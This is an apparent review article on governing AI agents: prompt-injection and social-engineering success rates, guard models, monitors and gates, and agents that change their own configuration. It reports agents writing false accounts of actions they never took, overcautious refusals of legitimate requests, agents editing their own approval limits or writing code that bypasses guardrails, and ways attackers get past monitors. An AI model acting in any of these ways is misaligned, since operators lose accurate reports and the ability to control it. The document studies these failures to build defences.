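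Each of the 11 models was vulnerable to some of the attacks. In Chinese, the attack success rate ranged from 16.9% for GPT-6 to 84.3% for Qwen3-8B, with a mean of about 54%. In English, the rate ranged from 38.8% to 94.4%, but those tests did not include GPT-6. GPT-5.4 had a higher rate in English (43.1%) than in Chinese (18.1%), while Gemini 3.1 had a lower rate in English (38.8%) than in Chinese (52.5%). An operator who tests an agent in one language therefore learns little about its resistance in another.

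The agents could check what they were told by contacting family members or looking up records, but on average they verified only about 14.5% of the suspicious claims in the Chinese tasks. The best model verified 31.6%. Attacks succeeded much more often when the agent had no way to check. In the hardest scenarios, accomplices controlled the channels through which the agent sought confirmation. For the shop, a manager's approval is therefore useful only if it arrives by a route the customer cannot influence.

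A safety prompt cut GPT-5.4's attack success rate in Chinese from 18.1% to 0.6%, which is strong evidence that instructions can matter. But when the attacker combined social engineering with prompt injection, the success rate was 45% even with the safety prompt. The prompt also raised the share of legitimate requests from real contacts that GPT-5.4 refused from 45% to 55%. Refusing that many would make a payment agent hard to use.

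With another model, GLM-5, the safety prompt reduced the attack success rate from 61.8% to 36.9%, but the model more often produced reports of actions it had not taken. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 195 such reports across the 160 Chinese tasks, including that it had called the police. A user who reads only the agent's messages could mistake these false reports for working safeguards.

Training by He and colleagues produced a better balance. They trained Qwen3-8B against an attacker that kept revising its methods, and rewarded the model at each turn for checking claims and resisting pressure. The success rate of attacks in Chinese fell from 84.3% to 38.8%, and the model wrongly refused only 5% of legitimate requests. Training can therefore improve self-governance a good deal, but an agent that still falls for more than a third of fraud attempts could not be left in sole charge of a bank account.

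### Injection rates in developers' own tests

Developers report much lower rates for prompt injection, at least in their newest models. VentureBeat cites the system card (safety report) that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, which reports that attacks on the model as a browser agent succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The rate without safeguards was 50.7% for an earlier model, Sonnet 4.6.

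The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5, released in July, across 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, shows that model doing at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test reported, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

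These figures show progress, but zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios does not prove that the agent is immune. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will meet, a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3% would be consistent with the result at 95% confidence. Attackers also concentrate on whatever still works instead of choosing at random.

An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% after ten attempts and about 63% after 100 (1 − 0.99^100). Even a low success rate per email can therefore be a serious risk for an agent that reads thousands of them.

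Measured attack success rates grow more slowly than this formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's figures for a model from November 2025: 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If attempts were independent, 4.7% would grow to 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The difference is probably because some situations are much harder to attack than others, so repeated failures suggest the next attempt will fail too. Success rates still rise steeply with more attempts. For Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, VentureBeat reports a rate of 17.8% on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% by the 200th with safeguards switched on.

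Claude Opus 4.8 had an injection rate of 0.5% in a safeguarded browser and a failure rate of 28% in the simulated shop. The two rates measure different things, and the shop test did not include Anthropic's browser safeguards. Conversation may also be harder to defend. A model can learn to ignore instructions on a web page because they are rarely legitimate, but it cannot ignore a customer, who may make both legitimate and illegitimate requests in the same conversation.

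### Whether prompt injection can be eliminated

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, has warned that prompt injection may never be fully solved at the model level. According to SuperAlign, the NCSC gave this warning because current models cannot reliably separate data from instructions. The Decoder notes that OpenAI made a similar admission in December 2025.

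Neither warning conflicts with Anthropic's falling rates. A developer can make successful attacks rarer without being able to rule them out, and a test covers only the attacks that someone thought to try. Dongol cites research by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers who adapted to their target bypassed twelve recent defences against manipulation. The NCSC's warning also applies only to the model and doesn't address what a mechanism outside it can achieve.

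### Why a second model is only a partial answer

An operator could have a separate language model or classifier, called a guard model, judge each action before it takes effect. The guard may resist a message that fooled the agent, but if it reads the same conversation, the attacker's text could fool it too.

Suppose an agent and its guard each fall for 10% of attack messages. If they fail independently, 1% of messages get past both, and an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one message through. If the guard uses the same underlying model as the agent, or was trained on similar data, a message that fools one is more likely to fool the other.

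A rule-based check cannot be persuaded, but it may miss a violation that is visible only in the conversation. Hashemi Rad and colleagues tested a rule-based check and a guard model in their simulated shop. The rule-based check looked at the proposed action, the database and earlier tool results. The guard model also read the policy and the whole conversation, but it allowed the action if its own check broke down. The mean failure rate fell from 39% to 31% with the rule-based check and to 30% with the guard model.

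A combined score credits an assistant for refusing an attack only to the extent that it completes the matching legitimate tasks. The rule-based check raised this score by 8.6 percentage points on average and the guard model by 2.0, with small declines for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. So although the guard model protected slightly better, it disrupted legitimate work more. Some of the remaining failures may have been permitted requests left unfinished, so the results do not show how often a customer persuaded the guard itself.

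### What a monitor can guarantee

Dongol instead asks what a monitor can guarantee when the model is as easy to manipulate as possible. The work covers agents that fix a plan before they read any untrusted material. A trusted program then carries out the plan and calls the language model for steps such as summarising an email. A trusted monitor allows or refuses every tool call, including any extra call that the manipulated model makes.

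Dongol defines security by comparing the real agent with an imaginary reference agent, which has the same plan and monitor but a model that never obeys untrusted material. Requiring that nothing an attacker receives depends on the user's private data would be too strict for a calendar assistant whose job is to tell people when its user is free.

The definition applies to any two values that the user's private data might have, such as two account numbers. If an attacker can send something that makes the real agent reveal which value is correct, the attacker must also be able to send something that makes the reference agent reveal it. An agent that meets this condition is "relatively secure", meaning that manipulation gives the attacker no information that the ordinary task could not have given.

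Suppose an attacker's email tricks the calendar assistant into sending the user's calendar. The definition permits this disclosure because a genuine meeting request would have obtained the same information. If the assistant also sends a password reset code, it does not meet the definition, because no meeting request would make the reference agent send one.

Dongol's main result is about a "fence", a rule for when the monitor withdraws tools from the agent. The monitor must withdraw every tool that injected text could cause the agent to call, do so no later than the first time the agent reads untrusted material, and never give the tools back. Under these conditions, every plan is relatively secure against an attacker who sees the content and order of the agent's messages. The proof does not depend on how readily the model follows injected instructions, but it assumes that each injection causes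 a single call and that when the model will follow them is fixed in advance. Dongol checked the proofs with Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies each logical step.

If the agent reads an untrusted email and a secret before the fence goes up, a call injected by the email can send the secret out first. Even putting up the fence after the agent reads the email but before it reads the secret can be too late, since the agent may already hold private data from an earlier session.

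Dongol also examined approvals. If the user approves only the use of a tool, a manipulated model can use that approval for a different call. Approving the exact content of the call prevents this, although an attacker who can time the messages may still learn whether a secret matches the approved text. The shop's staff should therefore approve a $250 refund on a named order to a named card, and the gate should accept only that payment.

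The fence can prevent an agent from doing its job. A refund agent must read the customer's message before it can decide anything, so a fence that then withdrew the payment tool would stop it from paying any refunds. The definition does not penalise this, because the reference agent works under the same monitor and loses the same tool. Even a monitor that refuses every call therefore counts as relatively secure, although it is useless in practice.

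The proof also leaves out much of what worries an operator. It covers information leaks, but not cases where a manipulated agent does something harmful without revealing anything, such as paying a refund it should have held. It excludes agents whose model chooses each step as it goes, including the refund agent and most others in the tests above. And it assumes, among other things, that the model cannot alter the plan or get around the monitor.

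### Harm within the limits

A gate can hold the $250 refund even if the customer has completely deceived the agent, as long as the gate does not rely on the agent for the facts. If it accepts the agent's note that a manager has confirmed the payment, the customer only has to persuade the agent to write the note. The manager has to send the confirmation directly to the gate.

The customer can also stay below the limit. The shop lets the agent refund up to $100 on its own, so a false story that wins a $90 refund breaks no rule the gate enforces. He and colleagues found that agents often judged each payment request separately and overlooked the growing total. A gate that checks one refund at a time has the same weakness, and would let through fifty fraudulent $90 refunds, worth $4,500. If the shop also capped the refunds the agent could pay on its own at $500 a day, the gate would stop the sixth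 refund, after the shop had lost $450.

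## What happens when the agent is reconfigured

A customer who deceives the refund agent usually gains one refund, but a change to the agent itself affects every later conversation. The change can also disable the check that should have caught it. Many such changes happen without an attacker, when suppliers release new models, engineers rewrite prompts, or agents add notes to their own memory.

### The parts that hold an agent's self-governance

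Whether the agent keeps to the $100 rule depends on at least six parts. The model's weights hold its general habits, the prompt holds the shop's rules, and the memory holds earlier events and instructions. Each tool has a written description, which the model reads to decide when to use the tool. The settings list the tools the agent may use and the actions that need approval. The software dependencies are libraries, mostly written by other people, that the surrounding program needs to run.

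| Part | Who might change it | Would the agent's own checks notice? | Would an external gate notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The supplier, through an update; the operator, by switching models | Unlikely, because the new model does the checking | No, it sees only the resulting actions |
| Prompt | The operator's staff; an attacker or the agent, if either can edit the file | Unlikely, because the checks take their rules from the prompt | No, but its own limits still apply |
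| Memory | The agent; the program that summarises its history; an attacker whose text gets stored | Sometimes, if the original instruction exists elsewhere | No, but it can reject a false note of an approval by checking with the manager |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's supplier; an attacker who gains access to the supplier | Unlikely, because the agent relies on the description | Only if the agent then proposes a forbidden action |
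| Settings | The operator; an attacker or the agent, if either can edit the file | Unlikely, because code that reads the settings applies the new ones | No, but limits stored in the gate still apply |
| Software dependencies | The library's supplier; an attacker; an agent that installs packages | Unlikely, because the altered code may run the checks | Only if the altered code sends a forbidden request through the gate |

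The agent's own checks miss most of these changes because they have no independent record to compare against. If someone changes the limit in the prompt to $1,000, the self-check applies $1,000. The last column describes a gate that checks only proposed actions. It also rarely detects the change, but it still holds the $250 refund.

Tool descriptions are easy to overlook. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) tested how agents cope with ordinary updates from their tool suppliers. Adding tools and rewriting descriptions were among the changes that lowered scores most. The agents still wrote valid tool calls, but the updates disrupted their usual way of working, and they made many redundant calls by trial and error. The test measured task errors, so it doesn't show how often such updates lead an agent to break a rule.

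### The argument that guardrails are self-regulation

Kaptein and colleagues classify built-in guardrails, such as output filters and self-critique steps, as self-regulation because they run under the agent's own authority. Any code the agent writes also runs under that authority. They give the example of an agent that writes a small function to send emails directly. The guardrail on the official email tool remains, but the agent no longer uses that tool.

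A second argument, which applies even to agents that cannot write code, is that the operator cannot audit, update or enforce an embedded guardrail separately from the agent that contains it. A shop with thirty agents would have thirty copies of the refund rule to inspect, and no simple way to know that all of them were current.

This argument is conceptual and rests on no experiment. Kaptein and colleagues call self-modification an emerging concern, because most agents that companies now use cannot run code freely. They accept that this ability would also threaten an external gate, since an agent might avoid the gate by starting new processes or contacting services directly. They therefore describe complete interception as an unproven assumption about the system's design. The gate is of little use unless the operator confines the agent or restricts its ability to run code.

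Makers of coding agents have had to patch products because an agent could write to its own approval settings. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (2026) evaluates a defence in Dispach, a program that keeps an agent's tools, schedules and message channels in one file. The agent can change some entries through a configuration tool without asking the user. The defence, a "floor" in that tool, blocks any change that would widen the agent's scope, such as adding someone to the list of people who may message it.

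The floor blocks the change even when the owner asks for it in conversation, because the tool cannot tell the owner's request from a stranger's. An owner who wants a wider scope has to edit the file by hand. But the floor covers only changes made through the configuration tool. An agent that can run commands on the computer can edit the file directly, so a deployment can rely on the floor only if its agent cannot run commands.

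### Rules that disappear from memory

The agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails had apparently lost her instruction when a program summarised its history. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how often such losses lead to violations. Each test gave an agent a rule, such as a ban on purchases above $100, followed by a long stretch of ordinary work. The surrounding program then summarised the history, and the agent was asked to do something the rule forbade.

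Across seven models and nine rules, no agent broke a rule while the full text was in view. After one summary, agents broke the rule in 30% of runs. The rate ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. For the purchase limit, it rose by 43 percentage points. In a subset of the tests, a separate model judged whether each summary had kept the rule. Agents never broke a rule that the summary had kept, but they broke 38% of the rules it had not kept.

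GLM-5.1's perfect score depended on its summaries. On the five organisation-specific rules, it committed violations in 7% of runs when working from its own summary and in 53% with one written by DeepSeek. An operator who changes only the summarising program may therefore change how well the agent complies.

Violations rose most for rules specific to an organisation, from 0% to 50% in the larger of Chen's two runs. Models often follow general safety norms, such as not deleting a production database, without an instruction, and violations of these rose by 6 points. A model has no reason to follow a rule like the shop's refund limit once the text is gone.

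Violations did not increase when the rule was in the system message, a part of the prompt that many programs preserve, but rose by 45 percentage points when the rule was an entry in memory. Reinserting the rule after every summary brought violations back to 0% in the main tests and added about 47 tokens. Chen deliberately used short summaries, and violations fell from 28% to 7% as the limit rose from 15 words to 300, so the headline rate is probably too high for programs that write longer summaries.

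An agent can keep doing its tasks competently after it has lost a limit on how it may do them, so an operator may not notice the loss from its work. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested frontier agents on long tasks. For the two models that can read a million tokens, how early the program began summarising barely affected performance. Yet the summaries dropped some of the rules that the agents could not read again from disk.

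### Model updates and changes under pressure

Replacing the model changes the component that interprets every rule. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang and Hsu (2026) gave three openly available models the same persona, memory and rules and tested their compliance in 12 regulated fields. Over 5,760 runs, some but not all switches between models changed behaviour significantly. All three models claimed full compliance, but their decisions under pressure differed. A new agent's claim that it follows the policy therefore cannot replace observing its behaviour.

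A supplier may also change a model without changing its name. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) ran an experiment eight times in May 2026 on a date-stamped version of GPT-4o and found a strong effect. Eight identical runs in June all showed no effect. The paper infers an unannounced update, though it has only this one case and no confirmation from the supplier. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a weaker example, in which database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. Ordinary variation between runs could explain that single failure.

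The best-documented case is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, Anthropic lowered the agent's default reasoning effort on 4 March 2026 to reduce long delays. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, quotes Anthropic's account of a second change, on 26 March, in which a bug kept clearing the agent's earlier thinking from resumed sessions. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the agent's prompt telling it to be less wordy, which reduced coding quality.

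Anthropic had changed a setting, the memory and the prompt in about six weeks, without changing the models. Users complained, but at first Anthropic could not reproduce the problems in internal use or in its evaluations. It had reversed or fixed all three changes by 20 April. The changes reduced the quality of the agent's work and did not remove a safety rule, but a weakened self-check could be just as hard to tell from ordinary variation.

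The first of those changes traded some quality for speed, and a team may do the same with a check. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, call checks inside the agent's process structurally the weakest, because the team that builds the agent also modifies the checks, in the same release and under the same pressure. Suppose refunds pile up before a holiday. An engineer could raise the limit to $300 in the same update that fixes the queue, and nobody else would have to agree.

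Oswal and Cadeddu don't measure how often teams do this, and they are developing a commercial control system that would benefit from the argument. They concede that built-in checks are simpler, faster and sufficient when an agent has a small, fixed set of actions, works within one organisation's systems, and no outsider will ever need proof of what it did.

### Gradual drift

An agent's behaviour can also shift while every action remains permitted. Suppose the refund agent used to pay 60% of claims below $100 and pass the other 40% to staff. After a model update, it pays 90%. Each payment is within the limit, so a gate that checks amounts allows them all.

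Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose a monitor for this problem. It allows an action *x* only when

*S*(*x*) ≥ *B*(*x*) + *ε*,

where *S* estimates the agent's capacity to act correctly, *B* is an estimated upper bound on risks that a single action does not reveal, and *ε* is a safety margin. *B* is the sum of three terms, covering drift, unequal treatment of different groups, and harm that emerges only from a sequence of actions. They describe the formula as a design principle, and each term needs its own statistical method.

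To detect drift, the monitor compares recent behaviour with a reference period using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ. If *p* is each outcome's recent share and *q* its share in the reference period, the divergence is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*q*) over all outcomes. For the refund agent, that is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. The monitor can respond by tightening its thresholds or stopping the agent, but it cannot loosen them, so an attacker cannot gradually train it to accept more.

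Marín and Chaudhary have built the system but leave its empirical evaluation to later work. To show that drift matters within a working session, they cite Rath's simulation of 847 workflows, in which task success fell by 42% and the decline typically began after 73 interactions. A person would also have to find the cause of any divergence, because a faulty batch of coffee machines would raise the share of paid claims just as a more lenient model would.

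### Who can change the check

The strongest reply to Kaptein and colleagues is that a check can run inside a program and still be safe from it. Computer scientists showed this in the 1990s with inlined reference monitors, security checks that a trusted tool inserts into a program before it runs.

Erlingsson and Schneider (1999), in *SASI Enforcement of Security Policies*, expressed each policy as a set of states and permitted moves between them. For the rule "send no messages after reading a file", the program begins in a state where it may do either. Reading a file moves it to a second state where sending a message is not permitted, and trying to send one halts the program. Their tool placed code for this policy before every instruction, then removed the copies that could make no difference.

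They had two reasons to put the monitor inside. Switching to a separate monitor at each check takes time, and a separate monitor sees only the events that cross its boundary. A monitor inside can follow events in the program's own terms, such as a web browser opening a helper application. It remains secure under three conditions:

- The program cannot change the data that the monitor uses.
- The program cannot skip the monitor's code.
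- The program cannot modify its own code or cause other code to run, because new code could defeat the first two protections.

In Erlingsson and Schneider's version for Java programs, the language's own rules prevented access to the monitor's data, but policies also had to forbid the program from loading new code while it ran. In small speed tests, the inserted checks were not measurably slower than Java's existing ones. The researchers considered neither of their two prototypes practical, mainly because real policies were awkward to write in their notation. Vanoverberghe and Piessens, in *A Caller-Side Inline Reference Monitor for an Object-Oriented Intermediate Language*, point out that intercepting every relevant event is not trivial in modern programming languages.

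A refund agent with four fixed tools and no way to run code can meet all three conditions, because nothing the model writes can alter the code that checks the amount. An agent that writes and runs its own scripts in the same process breaks the third condition as part of its normal work.

Some recent systems combine the two positions. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) describe one, FORGE, in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. FORGE inserts code wherever the agent's program calls a model or a tool. That code suspends the call and requests a decision from a monitor outside the agent. FORGE's guarantee excludes any policy that would let the agent modify the policy itself or the running process. *Kairos* notes that building monitors into agents still has a drawback, because someone has to establish the guarantee again after every update.

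Who can change a check is a better guide to its security than where it runs. A limit enforced by a separate service offers no protection if the agent can edit the file that stores it. A check inside the agent's program is secure against an agent that cannot touch the code, but an engineer in a hurry can still change it. Moving the check to a service that the same engineer maintains protects it from the agent but not from the engineer. Neither of them can change a limit set at the payment company.

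*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes a design in which an agent may write new operating instructions, but they become permanent only after passing a test on recorded cases. The agent cannot edit the evaluator, the gate, the recorded cases or the log of accepted changes. The design assumes that the agent is not trying to get around it, and it cannot detect harm in situations the recorded cases do not cover.

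*Ouroboros* (2026) lets a coding agent rewrite its own code and prompts. Several models review each change, and the operator's emergency stop must always work. The reviewers are also language models, so they may make the same errors as the agent.

### When the gate approves a compromised agent

Even a check that nobody can tamper with may fail to detect that the agent itself has changed. Oswal and Cadeddu describe an agent that had a software dependency replaced with a malicious version the day before. The agent presents valid credentials and requests only permitted actions, so the gate approves them. The log records these actions accurately, but nothing in it shows that the agent is compromised.

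At the shop, an altered tool description might lead the agent to treat every complaint as proof of a fault and request a $90 refund each time. A daily cap would limit the loss, but the gate would have no signal that anything was wrong with the agent. This is not an argument for self-governance, because the agent's own checks would depend on the same altered description. A gate therefore also needs information about the agent's current configuration, including its tool descriptions.

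Kaptein and colleagues propose that the operator register each agent's definition along with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the definition. At the start of each task, the gate recomputes the hash and refuses to proceed if it differs from the registered one. A legitimate change therefore requires a new registration. A digital signature would add evidence of who approved the registered version, provided that neither the agent nor an attacker can use the signing key.

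Making the policy read-only protects its rules while a task is running. The agent can read the rules, but changing them requires an account it cannot use. This would stop an agent from raising its own limit, but it would not stop a manipulated agent from ignoring a limit that no gate enforces.

A hash computed at the start of a task also misses later changes, such as a package the agent installs halfway through. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests tying the agent's credentials to hashes of its prompt, model identifier, tools and memory, so that any change cancels the credentials and forces a new authorisation. Memory is the hardest of these to check because it changes in ordinary use. A strict comparison would stop the refund agent whenever it saved a note about a customer, but if memory were left out, the check would miss an instruction planted there.

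Provenance checks examine where each part of the agent came from, such as who built a library and from what source code. They can reject a malicious dependency of unknown origin even if the operator registered it, which a hash check alone cannot do. Oswal and Cadeddu have built tools that analyse an agent's components, but their gate does not yet use the results when approving an action. They warn that a check made at deployment can be out of date when a request arrives, because a library may have updated itself or a model's address may now lead to a different model.

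None of these measures lets the operator inspect a model that runs on a supplier's computers. The operator can record the version name, but the GPT-4o case suggests that the same name may not guarantee the same behaviour. The remaining option is to test what the agent does. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent whenever its supplier releases a new model version, discarding the old record of normal behaviour, and reinstating the agent only after it passes new tests. This works only if the operator learns of the change, so the shop would also need to run some tests on a schedule, including one with a $250 refund that the agent should hold.

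The operator must also confirm that the safeguards are working. Oswal and Cadeddu report that a verifier in their own system verified nothing for fifty days while its status read "ready", because the status depended on the absence of errors. The shop could guard against this by occasionally submitting a deliberately altered configuration and checking that the gate rejects it.

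## How an external gate decides, and how it compares in tests

Even a gate that works as designed can decide badly if its policy is wrong or too loose. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes one gate, the Open Agent Passport, in enough detail to follow a decision from start to finish. Published in March 2026, it is an open specification, with working software, for checking an agent's tool calls before they run. The passport itself is a digitally signed record that identifies an agent and states which kinds of action it may take and within what limits.

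### A $450 refund, step by step

Suppose a customer tells the shop's refund agent that a $450 coffee machine arrived broken. The agent's passport allows refunds of up to $100, but the agent proposes to pay the full amount. The gate then works through six steps:

1. Intercept the call: the program that runs the agent pauses the refund and sends the details to the gate. The model does not control this step, so a customer who persuades the model cannot get it to skip the check.
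2. Establish which agent is asking: the gate verifies the signature on the passport. It refuses the call if the passport has expired, if someone has suspended it, or if it does not list refunds.
3. Fetch the policy: the gate looks up the rules for refunds and refuses the call if it finds none. It also checks how thoroughly someone has verified the party behind the agent. In the published refund policy, a verified account on the software site GitHub is enough.
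4. Evaluate the parameters: three rules compare the amount with the limit and check that the currency and the stated reason are on permitted lists. The amount is over the limit, so the gate refuses the refund.
5. Allow, refuse or escalate: if no rule had refused the refund, the gate would have checked whether the passport requires approval. It would then have either passed the refund to a person or allowed it.
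6. Record the decision: the gate signs a log entry with the agent, the tool, the parameters, the decision and the time, even when it refuses the call.

The shop's own rule sends large refunds to a member of staff, but the algorithm refuses anything over the limit before checking whether approval is required. If the shop raised the limit to $1,000 and required approval, even a $20 refund would go to staff, because the approval setting does not depend on the amount. Uchibeke's software does not yet implement escalation, so operators have to build it into the surrounding program. For example, the shop's program could respond to a "limit exceeded" refusal by adding the refund to a queue, and staff could then pay it from their own account.

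The rules can only compare values and look them up in lists, so the evaluation always finishes. Whether its result actually controls the payment depends on three trust assumptions:

- The program that runs the agent calls the gate before every tool call.
- The gate's software evaluates the rules deterministically.
- Nobody has compromised the keys that sign the passports and decisions.

The first assumption is Anderson's "always invoked" requirement. Another company's servers may make the decision, but the code that enforces it runs in the agent's process. Uchibeke acknowledges that an attacker who controls that process can bypass the gate. The shop's fifth option, a separate service that alone holds the payment credentials, would prevent this bypass.

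### What the bounty test measured

Uchibeke founded APort Technologies, which develops and operates the Open Agent Passport software, and so has an interest in how well it performs. The company runs a public contest in which people try to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. The contest has five tiers, with a $5,000 prize for beating the hardest.

In the easiest tier, participants succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts, or 74.6%. In 202 of these attempts, the model never requested a transfer, so its own judgement may have stopped about a quarter of the total. The other 586 reached the gate, which refused only five. In the hardest tier, none of the 879 attempts succeeded.

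Both tiers had the same model and the same gate, and only the policy differed, so this is not a comparison between a model and a gate. In the easiest tier, the policy allowed transfers to any recipient, with high limits. In the hardest, it permitted no actions and set a limit of $0. A gate with that policy refuses every transfer, including legitimate ones, so an attacker can succeed only by bypassing the gate or exploiting a fault in its software.

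Uchibeke elsewhere describes the hardest tier as permitting transfers to approved recipients within a limit, which would be a more demanding test. The published totals don't show whether the tier worked that way. At least 945 of its 1,911 refusals were for actions missing from the passport, but at least 308 were for something other than a missing action or a malformed request. The contest also did not measure how many legitimate transfers the gate refused.

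Zero successes in 879 attempts is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. That calculation assumes the attempts were independent, but participants could try repeatedly and chose their own tier. They also mostly used persuasion instead of technical attacks, so the contest hardly tested whether someone could get the program to skip the gate.

In several sessions, participants convinced the model that a transfer was legitimate and urgent, but the gate still refused it. This is good evidence that persuading the model does not defeat a fixed limit. Results from the easiest tier are equally good evidence that a gate with a permissive policy stops almost nothing.

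### Rules in code and judgement by a model

The Open Agent Passport is a rule-based check, so someone has to turn the policy into comparisons and lists before the gate can apply it. A guard model reads the policy in ordinary language. If the shop adds a sentence exempting recalled products from the $100 limit, a guard model can take it into account immediately, while a rule-based check needs a new condition and a reliable list of recalled products.

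Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, had a language model and a coded rule checker judge the same 3,311 tool calls. The model gave a verdict on every call, but the checker could not decide 275 of them from the available evidence. The two disagreed on 191 of the other 3,036, and in 180 of those cases the model passed a call that the checker classed as a violation. Shang and colleagues did not resolve all the disagreements, so some may be errors in the checker, but the model was clearly more lenient.

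Rules in code can also depend on what happened earlier in a task. Palumbo and colleagues write the policies for FORGE in Datalog, a language in which rules derive new facts from known ones. FORGE records which earlier messages and tool results each step may have depended on, so a rule could refuse a refund above $100 unless it followed from a manager's approval. Another rule can mark as untrusted anything the agent derives from an untrusted document, and anything it derives from that in turn. An instruction hidden in the document would then still be marked untrusted after several rounds of summarising.

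This caution can also block harmless actions, because FORGE treats each message from the model as dependent on everything in the history the model was given, even if the model used little of it. The guarantee assumes that FORGE intercepts every relevant action and keeps an accurate record of events.

A language model can also write the rules once, with code enforcing them from then on. Palumbo and colleagues warn that the model may omit a clause or add one that the original policy doesn't support. They recommend checking that every requirement has a rule and that every rule comes from a requirement. A person can do this before the rules take effect, but can't check a guard model's verdicts in advance because the model produces them during the task.

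*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) tested rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote for a simulated household robot. The rules had 96% precision and 71% recall, so nearly all the actions they stopped were hazardous, but they missed almost three in ten hazards. The paper also gives 96% as the share of hazardous cases stopped, which conflicts with the 71% recall. One rule meant to prevent spills banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a plant.

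### A guard model compared with an agent that polices itself

Shang and colleagues at AWS AI Labs compared guard models with an agent that polices itself. They built a test called PolicyGym from simulated business systems with working tools and databases. Its ten kinds of rule include limits on amounts, hours when an operation is forbidden, and bans on using other people's records. Every violation involves a tool the agent is allowed to use, so a guard has to examine the details of the action, as with the $450 refund.

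Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote requests intended to produce either a violation or a compliant action, and Claude Sonnet 5 acted as the agent. The main test has 535 threat episodes, in which the recorded calls include a violation, and 535 harmless ones. A second test uses 304 episodes from groups of scenarios that the guard was not trained on. An episode counts as a successful attack if even one violating call runs before anything blocks it.

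The researchers trained their guard from Qwen3-14B, an openly available model, over ten rounds. In each round, the attacking model wrote new requests and the guard judged the resulting calls. The researchers then trained the guard on a balanced mix of violations and compliant calls, including cases it had got wrong. The attacking model drew on a set of strategies that grew from 18 to 25 as the researchers added ones that passed their tests.

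| What decides | Attack success, main test | Harmless episodes refused, main test | Attack success, new scenarios | Harmless episodes refused, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, without the policy | 98.5% | 0.0% | 99.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, with the policy | 14.8% | 8.8% | 13.2% | 9.2% |
| PolicyGuard-4B | 32.5% | 2.8% | 28.3% | 0.7% |
| GPT-6-luna | 16.6% | 15.1% | 13.8% | 19.1% |
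| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.5% | 5.2% | 14.5% | 6.6% |
| Clef-Flash | 13.5% | 12.1% | 10.5% | 13.2% |
| Phi-4 | 15.0% | 28.4% | 17.1% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 19.6% | 3.6% | 17.1% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, after training | 8.2% | 7.5% | 7.9% | 5.9% |

The first row's result follows almost entirely from the test's design, because the researchers collected the violations from an agent that could not see the policy. The second row is more informative. Putting the policy in the prompt prevented most violations, but the agent still broke the policy in about one threat episode in seven and refused about one harmless request in eleven.

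Attacks succeeded 44% less often with the trained guard than with the self-policing agent in the main test, and 40% less often in the new scenarios. That is between five and seven fewer successful attacks per 100 threat episodes. The guard also refused fewer harmless requests.

The other guards did much worse. PolicyGuard-4B, a specialised policy-checking model, let through more than twice as many attacks as the agent policing itself. GPT-6-luna also did worse than the agent in the main test, though the difference was only ten episodes out of 535 and could be chance. It refused far more harmless requests as well. Of the six guards without the new training, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Clef-Flash stopped more attacks than the agent in the main test, and only Clef-Flash did so in the new scenarios. An operator therefore cannot assume that an external check is better than the agent's own.

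### What the guard comparison leaves out

An operator could give the agent the policy and also use a guard to check its calls, but Shang and colleagues did not test that combination. They tested their guards on a fixed set of calls from the agent that had not been given the policy.

By a rough calculation from the published rates, an attack would get past both the agent and the trained guard in about 1.2% of threat episodes (0.148 × 0.082) if the two failed independently. The rate would be 8.2% if the agent broke the policy in every episode that the guard missed. The pair would also refuse more harmless requests, about 15.6% if their errors were independent, compared with 8.8% for the agent alone.

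The independent case is probably too optimistic, because adding a guard model to Hashemi Rad and colleagues' simulated shop removed only about a quarter of the failures.

The results also depend on which verdicts stop a call. The guard can give five: pass, monitor, verify, modify and block. In the table, only "block" stops a call. When the researchers also stopped every call marked "verify" or "modify", the trained guard's attack success rate in the main test fell from 8.2% to 3.0%, while its over-blocking rose from 7.5% to 12.5%. With the same change, the untrained guard's attack success rate fell from 19.6% to 3.2%, with over-blocking of 14.6%. Stopping these extra calls therefore reduced successful attacks more than ten rounds of training did. If the shop sent every call the trained guard stopped to staff, about one harmless request in eight would wait for a person.

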